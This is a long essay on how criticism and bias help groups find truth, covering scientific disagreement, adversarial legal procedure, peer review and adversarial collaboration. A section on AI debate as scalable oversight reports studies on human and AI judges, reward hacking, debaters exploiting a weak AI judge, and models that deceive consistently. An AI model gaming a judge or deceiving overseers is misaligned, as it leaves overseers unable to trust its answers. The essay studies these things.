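Peters, in *Illegitimate Values, Confirmation Bias, and Mandevillian Cognition in Science*, gives the example of five scientists who have four weeks to work out where life came from. Each favours a different explanation, and none fits all the evidence. If they treat all five evenly, they may give up on each one as soon as it runs into trouble. If each scientist is biased towards one, they will work harder to find support for it, and will question other assumptions before abandoning it. The group will then have explored all five explanations more thoroughly, and can choose the one that best survives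 everybody's criticism.

Peters's five scientists are evenly split, and Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues found that bias does no harm in that case. They found no sign of a benefit either, but their model leaves out the one Peters has in mind. Real scientists may work much harder on a theory they love, whereas the simulated ones examine one argument per step whether or not they care about it.

Peters also relies on the selective laziness experiments to claim that scientists will make up for missing their own errors by spotting other people's. But people in those experiments also rejected many good arguments. If the five scientists do the same, they may reject the right explanation along with the wrong ones.

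Peters doubts that paying scientists to work on unpopular theories would work as well, because outside rewards can weaken people's own motivation, though it would spread out their effort without making them biased. He accepts that his argument holds only where people have diverse views, criticise one another and have roughly equal power and resources. It doesn't apply, for instance, when a drug company can fund most of the research and suppress results it dislikes.

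### Who gains from a criticism

Farrell hoped that people would seek out criticism and use it to improve their ideas. In a comment under his post, Neil Levy agreed that criticising others is one of the most important things people can do, but thought this lesson was still too individualistic. He expected that the person criticised wouldn't recognise the strength of the objection or accept it. Nor would they regard it as a favour, and Levy agreed that it wasn't one. He thought that the community benefits, and that human reasoning developed to give communities accurate beliefs.

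The group experiments count against the strongest version of this. Many people accepted a correction, and some could then solve similar problems on their own. But they were correcting a slip on a logic problem they had first seen a few minutes earlier. Levy is more likely to be right about someone who has defended a theory in public for years. Omar's objections might then be most useful to undecided colleagues, like Mill's calm bystander.

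Groups may need open-minded people as well as critics. Cardiff University's *How should we live our intellectual lives* recommends having open-minded people moderate debates or decide their outcomes, as editors and jurors do, because strongly biased opponents can end up further apart after arguing. A group could then use the arguments of people who never change their minds.

### Democracy

Farrell did not mean his advice for politicians, but he, Mercier and Schwartzberg think the same psychology matters for democracy. They disagree with critics who say that ordinary citizens are too biased to govern themselves, and think these critics rely on outdated psychology. But they also think that some defenders of democracy, who appeal to mathematical models of wise crowds, are too optimistic about when crowds get things right.

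They would rather find out which groups succeed and which fail, as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom did for communities that share resources such as fisheries and pastures. Judging by the simulations, an assembly in which nine in ten members start on the same side may need outside critics far more than an evenly divided one, and two hostile parties may be able to learn from each other if each sometimes accepts the other's evidence. These are guesses until somebody tests them on real assemblies, where members also bargain, obey party leaders and disagree about what counts as a good outcome.

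Good individual reasoning may not be enough. Crooked Timber's *Skepticism and human reason* (2023) reports that the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright suspects optimists are right about how well individuals can reason, but thinks they have no answer to pessimists about society as a whole, where some people are much richer and more powerful than others. Peters's argument has the same weakness, because it depends on people having roughly equal power. If Ruth owns the firm, Omar may keep his best objections to himself.

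## Debate before a judge

Omar may speak more freely if Ruth doesn't have the final say. Suppose they argue in front of Leila, who owns the firm and hasn't made up her mind. Lawyers call this an adversarial procedure, and courts in the United States and Britain use it. In the inquisitorial procedure used in most of continental Europe, Japan and Latin America, the judge actively helps to find the evidence.

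An adversarial procedure makes use of each side's bias. Ruth and Omar each want to find the flaws in the other's case, so both cases get a hostile reader. Neither of them has to judge fairly, because Leila is the judge. If Mercier and Sperber are right about listeners, she should be more objective than either of them.

Leila still depends on the skill of the people arguing. Suppose Omar makes an argument and Ruth attacks it whether or not it is sound. If it is flawed, she has an 80% chance of finding the flaw. If she finds no flaw, she makes a bad objection. Leila accepts 70% of good objections and 30% of bad ones, so she rejects the argument 62% of the time if it is flawed and 30% of the time if it is sound, a likelihood ratio of about 2. If Ruth finds only 40% of flaws, because she is less skilled or Omar keeps the relevant records to himself, the ratio falls to about 1.5. If Leila can't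 tell good objections from bad, the ratio is 1 and she learns nothing from the debate.

Omar's replies can help her. If he exposes so many of Ruth's bad objections that Leila accepts only 10% of them, the ratio rises to almost 6.

### When competition brings out the facts

Economists have studied a version of this problem in which the parties can hide evidence but can't forge it. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between such parties gives a decision-maker all the relevant information.

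A judge can sometimes learn the truth from one party alone. Suppose the firm's records show exactly how many months two juniors would save, and Ruth tells Leila that it is "at least two". If Leila knows that Ruth has the records and wants the figure to look high, she should assume it is exactly two, because Ruth would have shown her a higher figure if the records supported one. Ruth therefore gains nothing by being vague and might as well give the exact figure.

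A less suspicious Leila might take "at least two" to mean about three. If her estimate is too high, it hurts Omar, and if it is too low, it hurts Ruth. Whichever of them it hurts wants to show her the records, and can correct her mistake by doing so. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, all the information is disclosed if, whatever the truth is, somebody wants it known.

Ruth and Omar don't always meet this condition. They both want the firm to hire engineers, so neither has a reason to mention that the real problem is the old software. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that competition is not generally enough when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or badly informed, unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or the decision-maker is trying to serve those parties. In other cases, Leila needs to hear both sides and also be sceptical.

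### Why two advocates may find more than one investigator

Ruth and Omar already had the evidence in that example. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) considered who will make the effort to find evidence.

Suppose Leila hires one neutral investigator. Looking for evidence in favour of the juniors takes a day, and looking for evidence in favour of the senior engineer takes another. Each search has a 60% chance of success. Leila picks a plan if she sees evidence for that plan only. If she sees evidence for both or neither, she compromises. She can't observe how hard the investigator worked, so she pays a bonus when the report leads to a clear decision.

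An investigator who searches for one side has a 60% chance of the bonus. Searching for both sides lowers the chance to 48% (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), because the investigator then gets the bonus only if exactly one search succeeds. The second day of work may turn up evidence that cancels out what the investigator already has, so no bonus of this kind, however large, will make the investigator do both searches.

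Leila could instead pay Ruth a bonus if the juniors win and Omar a bonus if the senior engineer wins. If both search, each has a 24% chance of winning, and anyone who doesn't search has no chance. A bonus worth a little over four days' pay makes searching worthwhile for each of them. On average, Leila pays only for the two days of work.

When searches succeed less often, one investigator can still do the job but costs more. If each search has a 30% chance of success, a second search raises the chance of a bonus from 30% to 42%. The investigator will find the second day worthwhile only if the bonus is more than eight days' pay, so Leila pays on average about three and a half days' wages for two days of work.

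This argument doesn't assume that anyone is biased, but it does depend on Leila paying for results. If she could pay for each piece of evidence, one investigator would do as well as two advocates, and scientists and civil servants often do get credit for good work that produces no results.

One disadvantage of advocates is that they may hide evidence. While looking for evidence in favour of the juniors, Ruth may find evidence against them, which she has no reason to mention. If Omar has found nothing, Leila may then compromise when she should have chosen his plan. A single investigator may also hide evidence if she finds good evidence for both plans, as would happen 36% of the time in the first example. She may suppress the evidence for one plan to have something decisive to report.

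Other models differ on which procedure is better. In Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, the adversarial procedure is better even though the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) found that neither procedure is always better. In their model, an adversarial court relies on the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while an inquisitorial court averages a neutral sample.

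The answer depends on how the estimates are distributed. Suppose there are ten independent estimates of the months saved, and Leila hears only the highest and lowest. If the estimates are spread evenly over a fixed range, the midpoint of those two is typically about a third closer to the truth than the average of all ten. If they follow a bell curve, in which extreme estimates are flukes, the midpoint is typically about a third further away.

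None of these models separates attacking an opponent's case from building one's own, the distinction that matters most for Farrell. Fluet and Lanzi (2021) separated the two in a model of cross-examination, where each side gathers evidence and decides what to disclose, and a cross-examiner tries to convince the court that the opponent is withholding something. Without suitable safeguards, cross-examination makes verdicts worse. The cross-examining side wins more cases that it should lose, and it gathers less evidence of its own because it can win by discrediting the other side. Criticism can therefore reduce research, at least when critics are rewarded for winning.

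### Experiments on legal procedure

The legal theorist Lon Fuller argued that hearing from two opposed advocates stops a judge from settling on a familiar answer too early. In 1972 John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested this by giving some participants an initial bias about a case. The participants then heard the facts either from two people who each presented one side or from one person who presented both. The initial bias had significantly less effect on the verdicts of those who heard two people.

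The legal scholar Mirjan Damaška criticised the study two years later. One weakness is that someone reading out both sides' facts is a poor imitation of an inquisitorial judge, who questions witnesses and decides what to investigate. The experiment suggests that dividing the same facts between two speakers helps a biased listener, but it is much weaker evidence about which legal system is better.

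In 2000, Michael Block and his colleagues included the investigation in their experiment. Each dispute was between "Mr. Right", who deserved to win, and "Mr. Wrong", who deserved to lose. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled the questioning and a referee stayed silent until the verdict. In the inquisitorial version, the referee asked the questions.

| What the parties knew | More revealing and accurate procedure |
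|---|---|
| Only Mr. Wrong knew the fact that discredited him | Inquisitorial |
| Mr. Right also had a clue about that fact | Adversarial |

This fits Milgrom and Roberts's reasoning. Mr. Right wants the truth to come out, but he can't expose something he knows nothing about. A small hint reversed the result, so a motivated critic may need only some idea of where to look.

Block and Jeffrey Parker later examined cases in which the decisive fact stayed hidden. Inquisitorial referees were more accurate, although Shin's theory had predicted that adversarial referees would do better when one party knew more than the other. Adversarial referees also tended to split the disputed money equally, as Dewatripont and Tirole's theory predicts. In another experiment, Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins had two expert witnesses compete for jurors' trust. The competition led the experts to tell the truth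 and improved the jurors' decisions.

Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, reports that experimental subjects given a choice always prefer adversarial procedures, whatever their own country uses. But people may like having their own advocate for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The procedure can also be expensive, and the economist Gordon Tullock, among others, argued that opponents waste money trying to outspend each other.

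### AI models as debaters

Researchers have recently run many experiments in which AI models debate each other. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed such debates in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than they are. Two models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

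Early results were mixed. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and her colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, teams led by Julian Michael and Akbir Khan found that when only the debaters could see the text, debate helped judges more than "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. In 2024, Zachary Kenton's team showed AI judges the same material as the debaters and found that debate was often no better than letting the judge answer directly. So much of the earlier benefit probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge couldn't otherwise see.

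*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates when a critic helps a judge who can see everything. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles and defended its solution. In the debates, a critic running on the same model said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct.

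Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. (The score gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions.) In those three pairs, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions but rejected right ones about as often as before. They had become better at telling right from wrong, because if criticism had only made them stricter, they would have rejected more right solutions too.

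In the successful pairs, the critics were better than the judge at recognising mistakes, and the judges checked what the critics said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges did less checking themselves when there was a critic. In one of these pairs, judges without a critic worked through the solution themselves in 67% to 82% of their correct verdicts. With a critic, they did so in only 16% to 31%, and tended to accept and summarise the objection rather than test it.

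After a single round of criticism, further rounds in which both sides replied to each other didn't change the judges' accuracy. On the programming problems, a second adviser didn't help the judges as much as a critic did. This is good evidence that criticism can be more useful than further advocacy, but it comes from only five pairs of models, and these critics were free to agree. A critic who has to object, as Ruth does, may be less useful.

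In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debaters who had to defend assigned positions. The 507 human participants judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft in the 1970s or was only funding exploratory research. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers made sure about half the judges started with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

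| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41% | 58% |
| Questioned a single adviser | 51% | 49% |

The rise after a debate was statistically significant, but it overstates how much debate helped. The debate group started nine points below the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy would have risen by that much if everyone had simply guessed at random. Two other groups also read debates, as preparation for a discussion. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, and an improvement of around ten points is more believable and still useful.

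Discussing the debate with other people did not make judges more accurate. The group that did so was right 63% of the time before the discussion and 62% afterwards. Combining judges' separate answers by vote, with more weight for confident judges, gave 65%.

Researchers have also begun to train models with debate. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton's team, which found that such training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. In other work, debaters learned to exploit the weaknesses of an AI judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied 369 human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* and found that the way debaters present a case can also sway people's verdicts towards either side, right or wrong.

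### Judging a model that is usually right

In most debate experiments, each side is right half the time. Outside experiments, an adviser whom people consult is usually right, and the judge knows it. *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this situation, using models from 2023.

In Study 1, each of 192 people answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. The researchers chose the questions so that a language model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. They told participants only that the model was usually, but not always, correct.

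Participants first guessed alone and said how confident they were. Half of them then read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer. Finally, everyone could question a model for as long as they liked and revise their answer. The questioning took about seven minutes per problem.

People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by accepting its original answers. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the difference between the two groups' improvements was not statistically significant.

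Reading both sides' arguments did make people significantly more accurate when the model was wrong, and the researchers found no matching loss when it was right. They had not planned this analysis in advance, though. Such a benefit also adds little to the overall score, because the model was wrong only a quarter of the time. If reading both sides made people 12 points more accurate when the model was wrong, their overall score would rise by three points, and a loss of four points when the model was right would cancel that out.

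The arguments clearly made people more cautious. Someone who began at 50% would typically have ended up 83% confident in the model's answer without the arguments and 74% confident with them. Recchia and his colleagues had expected the arguments to help people adjust their confidence to whether the model was right, but found no significant sign of this. Much of the effect may therefore have come from people applying a stricter criterion, as in most of the research on disagreement. This caution had a downside, because people who had read both sides gave slightly less accurate probabilities overall.

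People reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model was originally wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer when the participant asked. In another 40, people caught it contradicting itself, combined several of its answers to work out the truth, or both. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

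In Study 2, people had more time and could use outside sources. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to research 48 questions for about 20 minutes each, after reading a model's answer and explanation. The model was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, written by the same model. Those with the list scored 73%, and the rest scored 74%. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

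### What the judge already believes

Some of this deference is reasonable. Suppose the model's answer is twice as likely to lose a debate when it is wrong as when it is right. A judge who starts out 75% confident in the answer should still be 60% confident after it loses, and so should still accept it. A loss should change this judge's verdict only if wrong answers are more than three times as likely to lose as right ones. If the model is right 95% of the time, they have to be more than 19 times as likely to lose. Even a perfectly fair judge therefore needs a more convincing critic to overrule a more reliable model.

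Bias makes this worse, because judges may also underrate objections to what they already believe. If the objection's likelihood ratio is really 4, a fair judge who starts out 75% confident in the answer should drop to 43% and reject it. A biased judge who gives the objection half its proper weight will drop to 60% and still accept the answer. The biased judge has counted the prior belief twice, once as a starting point and again when deciding how good the objection was.

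In an extreme case, Carro and colleagues told AI judges which general belief to hold. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before reading a debate and 8% afterwards. With a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93%. Debate seems to have given the model material to defend whichever view it started with, much as Lord and colleagues thought mixed evidence did for their students. A single adviser had the opposite effect, raising the model's accuracy from 11% to 21% when its belief was false and lowering it from 92% to 75% when its belief was true. Another judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did learn from debate, improving from 4% to 20% when it started with a false belief. These models may partly have been obeying the instruction to hold the belief, so the results are a poor guide to how people would behave.

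Results with human judges are more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with opposing beliefs about COVID-19. After a debate, these participants judged claims about it correctly 70.1% of the time. AI judges that played the part of particular people were correct 78.5% of the time. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate corrected far more people than it misled. People who were less confident beforehand seemed to gain about four points more than the rest, but that difference could easily be chance.

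Leila may be a good judge, then, mainly because she hasn't made up her mind. If she has, she could share the decision with people who disagree with her, but the judges need to differ in more than opinion. Carro and colleagues formed panels of seven AI judges, in which four started with one belief and three with the other. When the judges ran on various models and played different people, discussing the debate raised their accuracy from 58% to 64%. When all seven were copies of one model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, and outvoted judges gave in about twice as often when they were right as when they were wrong.

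## Peer review and adversarial collaboration

Scientific journals have long used a procedure like Leila's. In peer review, an editor sends each new paper to a few specialists, who look for faults and advise the editor on whether to publish it. If Farrell is right, the most useful reviewers are people who disagree with the paper. Journals rarely choose reviewers because they disagree, and an editor who did would have to work out which objections were sound.

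### Reviewers who dislike the result

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested whether reviewers' own theories affect how they judge a study. His subjects were 75 reviewers for a behaviourist psychology journal. Behaviourists often used rewards to change how children behave, but other psychologists had recently argued that children rewarded for an activity lose interest in it once the rewards stop.

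Mahoney sent the reviewers a paper about an experiment he had made up, in which some preschool children won toys for solving puzzles. Every copy had the same introduction and description of the method. In some copies the results supported the behaviourists, and in others Mahoney had swapped the data of two groups so that the results contradicted the behaviourists. Other copies had no results, or had ambiguous results followed by a discussion that favoured one side.

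He also made a mistake that he hadn't intended. The paper described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. The 67 reviewers who replied did not all notice:

| Version of the paper | Rating of the method (0 to 6) | Recommendation (0 = reject, 6 = accept) | Reviewers who noticed the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results for behaviourism | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3 of 12 |
| Results against behaviourism | 2.4 | 1.8 | 10 of 14 |
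| No results | 3.4 | 3.4 | 5 of 14 |
| Ambiguous results, discussion for behaviourism | 2.5 | 0.5 | 7 of 13 |
| Ambiguous results, discussion against behaviourism | 2.7 | 1.4 | 4 of 14 |

The first two rows are what Farrell would hope to see, because reviewers who disliked the results noticed a real mistake almost three times as often as those who liked them. But if one more of the 12 reviewers who liked the results had noticed it, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The last two rows point the other way, because more reviewers noticed the mistake when the discussion favoured their view. Across the clear and ambiguous results together, 10 of the 25 reviewers with a favourable paper noticed the mistake, compared with 14 of the 28 with an unfavourable one.

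The evidence that reviewers were harsher on unwelcome results is stronger. Reviewers who disliked the results rated the same method much lower and, on average, recommended rejection or major changes. Some of this was fair, since a reviewer who notices an impossible procedure should mark it down, but reviewers who liked the results apparently did not look for one.

People also look harder at results that are merely disappointing. The European Association of Science Editors' *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals judged a report of a medical trial that found either a difference between treatments or none. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version, rated its methods more highly, and found more errors in the version that found no difference. The size of this preference is uncertain. Discover's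 *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* describes a later experiment that found a real but not huge preference, although a few earlier studies had found larger effects.

### How many errors reviewers find

Other researchers have planted errors in papers. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. According to *The Peer Review Process*, none spotted more than five. Whether reviewers knew who the authors were or had to sign their reports made no difference.

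In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a larger test with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a leading medical journal. They sent each reviewer three papers with nine major and five minor errors in each. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

An editor who uses several reviewers will do better than this, but perhaps not by much. If every reviewer had a 29% chance of finding each error, three reviewers would together find 64%. In practice some errors are much easier to see than others. Suppose reviewers find each of two obvious errors 90% of the time and each of the other seven 11% of the time. One reviewer still finds 29% on average, but three find only 45%, because they mostly report the same two errors. The error that the BMJ's reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation,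 where something other than chance affected which patients got which treatment.

Reviewers may notice more errors than they report. One reviewer in a BMJ experiment wrote to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to look for more. Stopping early can't be the main reason for the low numbers, though, because then the reviewers who recommended rejection should have listed fewer errors than the others. Schroter and colleagues found that they listed more. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed the biased randomisation, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't.

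Training peer reviewers helps little. ASAPbio, a nonprofit that works on scientific publishing, reports that BMJ reviewers who took a short course found more major errors than an untrained group just afterwards, but not six months later. The course also made them more likely to recommend rejection. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training and similar help had no effect on the quality of their reports, although the estimate was imprecise.

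None of these experiments fully tests reviewers' judgement, because the researchers counted the errors that reviewers found but not the sound passages that they wrongly criticised. We therefore can't calculate the reviewers' d', or tell whether those who found the most errors were better at distinguishing errors from sound passages or just criticised more.

A preliminary study for the Peer Review Congress, a conference of journal editors and researchers, was more favourable. It concluded that the BMJ's whole review process was effective at catching errors in how researchers had carried out a study, but much worse at catching faulty assumptions behind it.

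Reviewers also disagree far more than they expect to. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance, Mahoney's reviewers predicted that their recommendations would agree at 0.72. The actual figure was 0.30, and for ratings of the method it was 0.03. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) reports agreement between 0.19 and 0.54 for psychology journals and between 0.31 and 0.37 for medical ones. It also describes a test in which Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted 12 published articles, under invented names, to the journals that had printed them. Editors recognised three of the articles and rejected eight of the other nine.

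If agreement between reviewers is 0.30, an editor would need to average about ten reviewers' ratings to reach a reliability of 0.8. But some disagreement is useful. Two reviewers who each find a different real flaw disagree about what is wrong with the paper, and they teach the editor more than two who find the same flaw. Mahoney warned that reviewers could agree perfectly just because they share a prejudice.

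### Choosing reviewers and judging between them

An editor can send a paper to an opponent of its authors, an ally or a neutral reviewer. Suppose that half of all papers have a serious flaw, and that the three reviewers are equally good at telling flawed papers from sound ones (a d' of about 1) and differ only in strictness. The opponent rejects 90% of flawed papers and 60% of sound ones, the neutral reviewer rejects 69% and 31%, and the ally rejects 40% and 10%.

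| What the editor hears | Chance that the paper is flawed |
|---|---|
| The opponent rejects it | 60% |
| The opponent approves it | 20% |
| The neutral reviewer rejects it | 69% |
| The neutral reviewer approves it | 31% |
| The ally rejects it | 80% |
| The ally approves it | 40% |
| The opponent and the ally both reject it | 86% |
| The opponent and the ally both approve it | 14% |
| The opponent rejects it and the ally approves it | 50% |

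An editor who consults both the opponent and the ally learns a lot if they agree. More than half the time, though, the opponent will reject the paper and the ally will approve it, and their verdicts then cancel out exactly. (The figures assume that each reviewer's mistakes are independent of the other's.)

The editor then has to read the reasons. Anyone can check in a few seconds that eight children don't divide into groups of three, so it doesn't matter that the reviewer who pointed this out hated the paper. An opponent's complaint that the authors have misunderstood the theory is much harder to check, and the editor may need a neutral specialist to assess it. Hostile reviewers are therefore most useful in fields where others can verify their objections, just as groups do best on problems whose answers members can prove.

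Many journals ask authors to suggest reviewers, and authors tend to suggest allies. Schroter, Tite and Hutchings compared these reviewers with ones chosen by editors at ten medical journals. Both groups wrote reports of similar quality, but the reviewers suggested by authors were more likely to favour publication, so they seem to have been more lenient rather than less able.

MacCoun notes that science lacks several features of adversarial courts. In court, everybody knows that the lawyers are advocates, both sides have one, the law sets who must prove what and to what standard, and a judge or jury settles the dispute. Scientists are supposed to be impartial, so a reviewer can act as an advocate without saying so. An editor who knows the field can often guess a reviewer's loyalties and allow for them, but asking the reviewer about them would be safer.

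A field may also have no opponent to ask. MacCoun mentions complaints that social scientists are too alike in their politics and backgrounds, and notes that the truth may not be among the positions being debated. Where one camp dominates, its members review nearly everything. The filter in the simulation of scientific debates blocked weak arguments for both theories equally, but real reviewers from the larger camp can accept their own side's weak work and block the minority's good work.

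### Reviewing a study before it has results

Mahoney suggested that reviewers judge a study's question and method without seeing its results. Journals now do this with registered reports. Researchers submit their introduction and planned method before they collect any data. Reviewers criticise the plan, the researchers improve it, and the editor can then promise to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers stick to the plan. They can't search the data for a different hypothesis that fits, so the study is also a more severe test in Mayo's sense.

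Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers, but in only 44% of the registered reports.

A rate of 96% is implausibly high. If studies have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which is a common target, only about 80% of them will get a positive result even when every hypothesis is right. Suppose ordinary studies really got positive results 44% of the time too. Of every 100, 44 would be positive and 56 negative. For 96% of the published ones to be positive, journals could publish all 44 positive studies but only two of the negative ones. The other 54 would have gone unpublished, or researchers would have reanalysed the data until they got a positive result.

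The true gap may be smaller, because researchers might choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, such as when they repeat another team's study that they don't believe. Scheel and colleagues think registered reports reduce selective publication and false positives, but they present this as a plausible explanation for the gap, not a proven one.

Criticism is more useful before the experiment because the authors can still act on it. A reviewer who notices the trouble with eight children at that point can tell the authors to recruit nine, while one who notices it afterwards can only say that the study is spoiled.

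Reviewers can still be prejudiced when the results are hidden. One of Mahoney's reviewers who saw no results wrote that the study would deserve publication only if the rewarded children got worse. Hiding the results may also remove some of the motivation to look for faults. Only 36% of the reviewers who saw no results noticed Mahoney's mistake, compared with 71% of those who saw results they disliked. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the results included a table of 12 children that made the mistake easier to spot. A journal that wants both a fair verdict on a study's plan and a determined search for its flaws could show the plan to people who expect the study to prove them wrong.

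### Designing a study with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with rival theories design a study together and agree in advance which results would count against each theory. Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman named the method in 2001 and thought they had invented it. A few months later, in an *Erratum* (2001), they apologised to Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke, who had settled a dispute about goal-setting in a similar way in 1988.

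In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) advise anyone tempted to attack a rival's paper to propose a joint study instead, and to ask a colleague whom both sides trust to arbitrate. Each side says which results would change its mind, at least to some extent, and how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter records these answers in case the two sides later remember them differently. The arbiter also controls the data, and may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating. Both sides sign the final article, and if they still disagree, each adds its own discussion, up to an agreed length.

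Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about a well-known puzzle concerning Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared about social justice. (She is not the Linda in the marriage puzzle.) Most people say that she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people judge how likely a description is by how well it matches their picture of Linda.

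People make this mistake less often when they estimate how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. But Kahneman and Tversky found that it came back when one group estimated the number of bank tellers and another the number of "bank tellers and active feminists". Hertwig replied that some people might take this phrase to mean everyone who is either a bank teller or an active feminist, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He expected the mistake to disappear with the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", while Kahneman expected it to remain. Both expected it to disappear with "bank tellers who are feminists".

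Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. In the first experiment, everybody judged one description of Linda and one unrelated category, high school teachers. These are the average estimates out of 100, with an asterisk where the estimate was significantly higher than the one for bank tellers:

| Description | One unrelated category | No unrelated categories | Five unrelated categories, ranked first |
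|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Wording with "and" | 39.9* | 30.4* | 26.4* |
| Wording with "and are" | 40.2* | 21.8 | 22.8* |
| Wording with "who are" | 34.6* | 23.1 | not tested |

The first experiment contradicted Hertwig's prediction for "and are" and both men's predictions for "who are". But a second story, about a man called James, produced no mistakes with any wording, which fit neither man's view. They had agreed that each side could then propose one more experiment. Hertwig suspected that the unrelated categories had affected the results, so he removed them, and the new results matched his predictions. Kahneman suspected that people think more analytically about a description when they see it alone. He added five unrelated categories and asked people to rank everything first, and the mistake returned with "and are" in both stories.

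Each man had found an experiment that came out his way, and Mellers and colleagues write that they disagreed at the end as they had at the start. They don't regard this as failure, because they wanted the work to produce surprising results and new hypotheses, and it did. Neither man had predicted that unrelated categories would matter so much. They discovered this because each was unhappy with a result and looked for what was wrong with it. Their protocol allows each side an extra experiment for this purpose, to use what they call "the fount of hindsight wisdom" that disliked results bring. Disconfirmation bias was useful here because a new experiment had to test each complaint.

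Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, who had no need to defend either man, later repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. Their conclusion was closer to Kahneman's.

### Two theories of consciousness

The largest adversarial collaboration so far compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Global neuronal workspace theory, whose best-known supporter is Stanislas Dehaene, holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. The broadcast begins with a sudden burst of activity called ignition and depends especially on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself. Its supporters think the most important network lies towards the back of the brain.

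Supporters of both theories met neutral researchers in Seattle in 2018, according to ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), the project's own account. They worked out where the theories' predictions differed and registered those predictions with the criteria for passing and failing. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in 2023 as a registered report, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*. Neutral researchers collected and analysed the data without the theorists. They had begun collecting it when the pandemic closed their laboratories in early 2020, three years before the plan was published.

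The results appeared in Nature seven years after the first meeting. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for between half a second and one and a half seconds. They measured brain activity with scanners that track blood flow, with sensors that pick up magnetic fields, and with electrodes inside the brains of 34 patients with epilepsy. They tested three predictions of each theory:

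| Question | Global neuronal workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about what a person sees? | In the prefrontal cortex, among other places. True of the kind of picture, but mostly not of which way it faced. | At the back, and adding prefrontal activity gives no further information. This held. |
| What happens while a picture stays in view? | Ignition in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appears and again when it disappears. The second ignition was missing. | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture. This held for the kind of picture, but not for which way it faced. |
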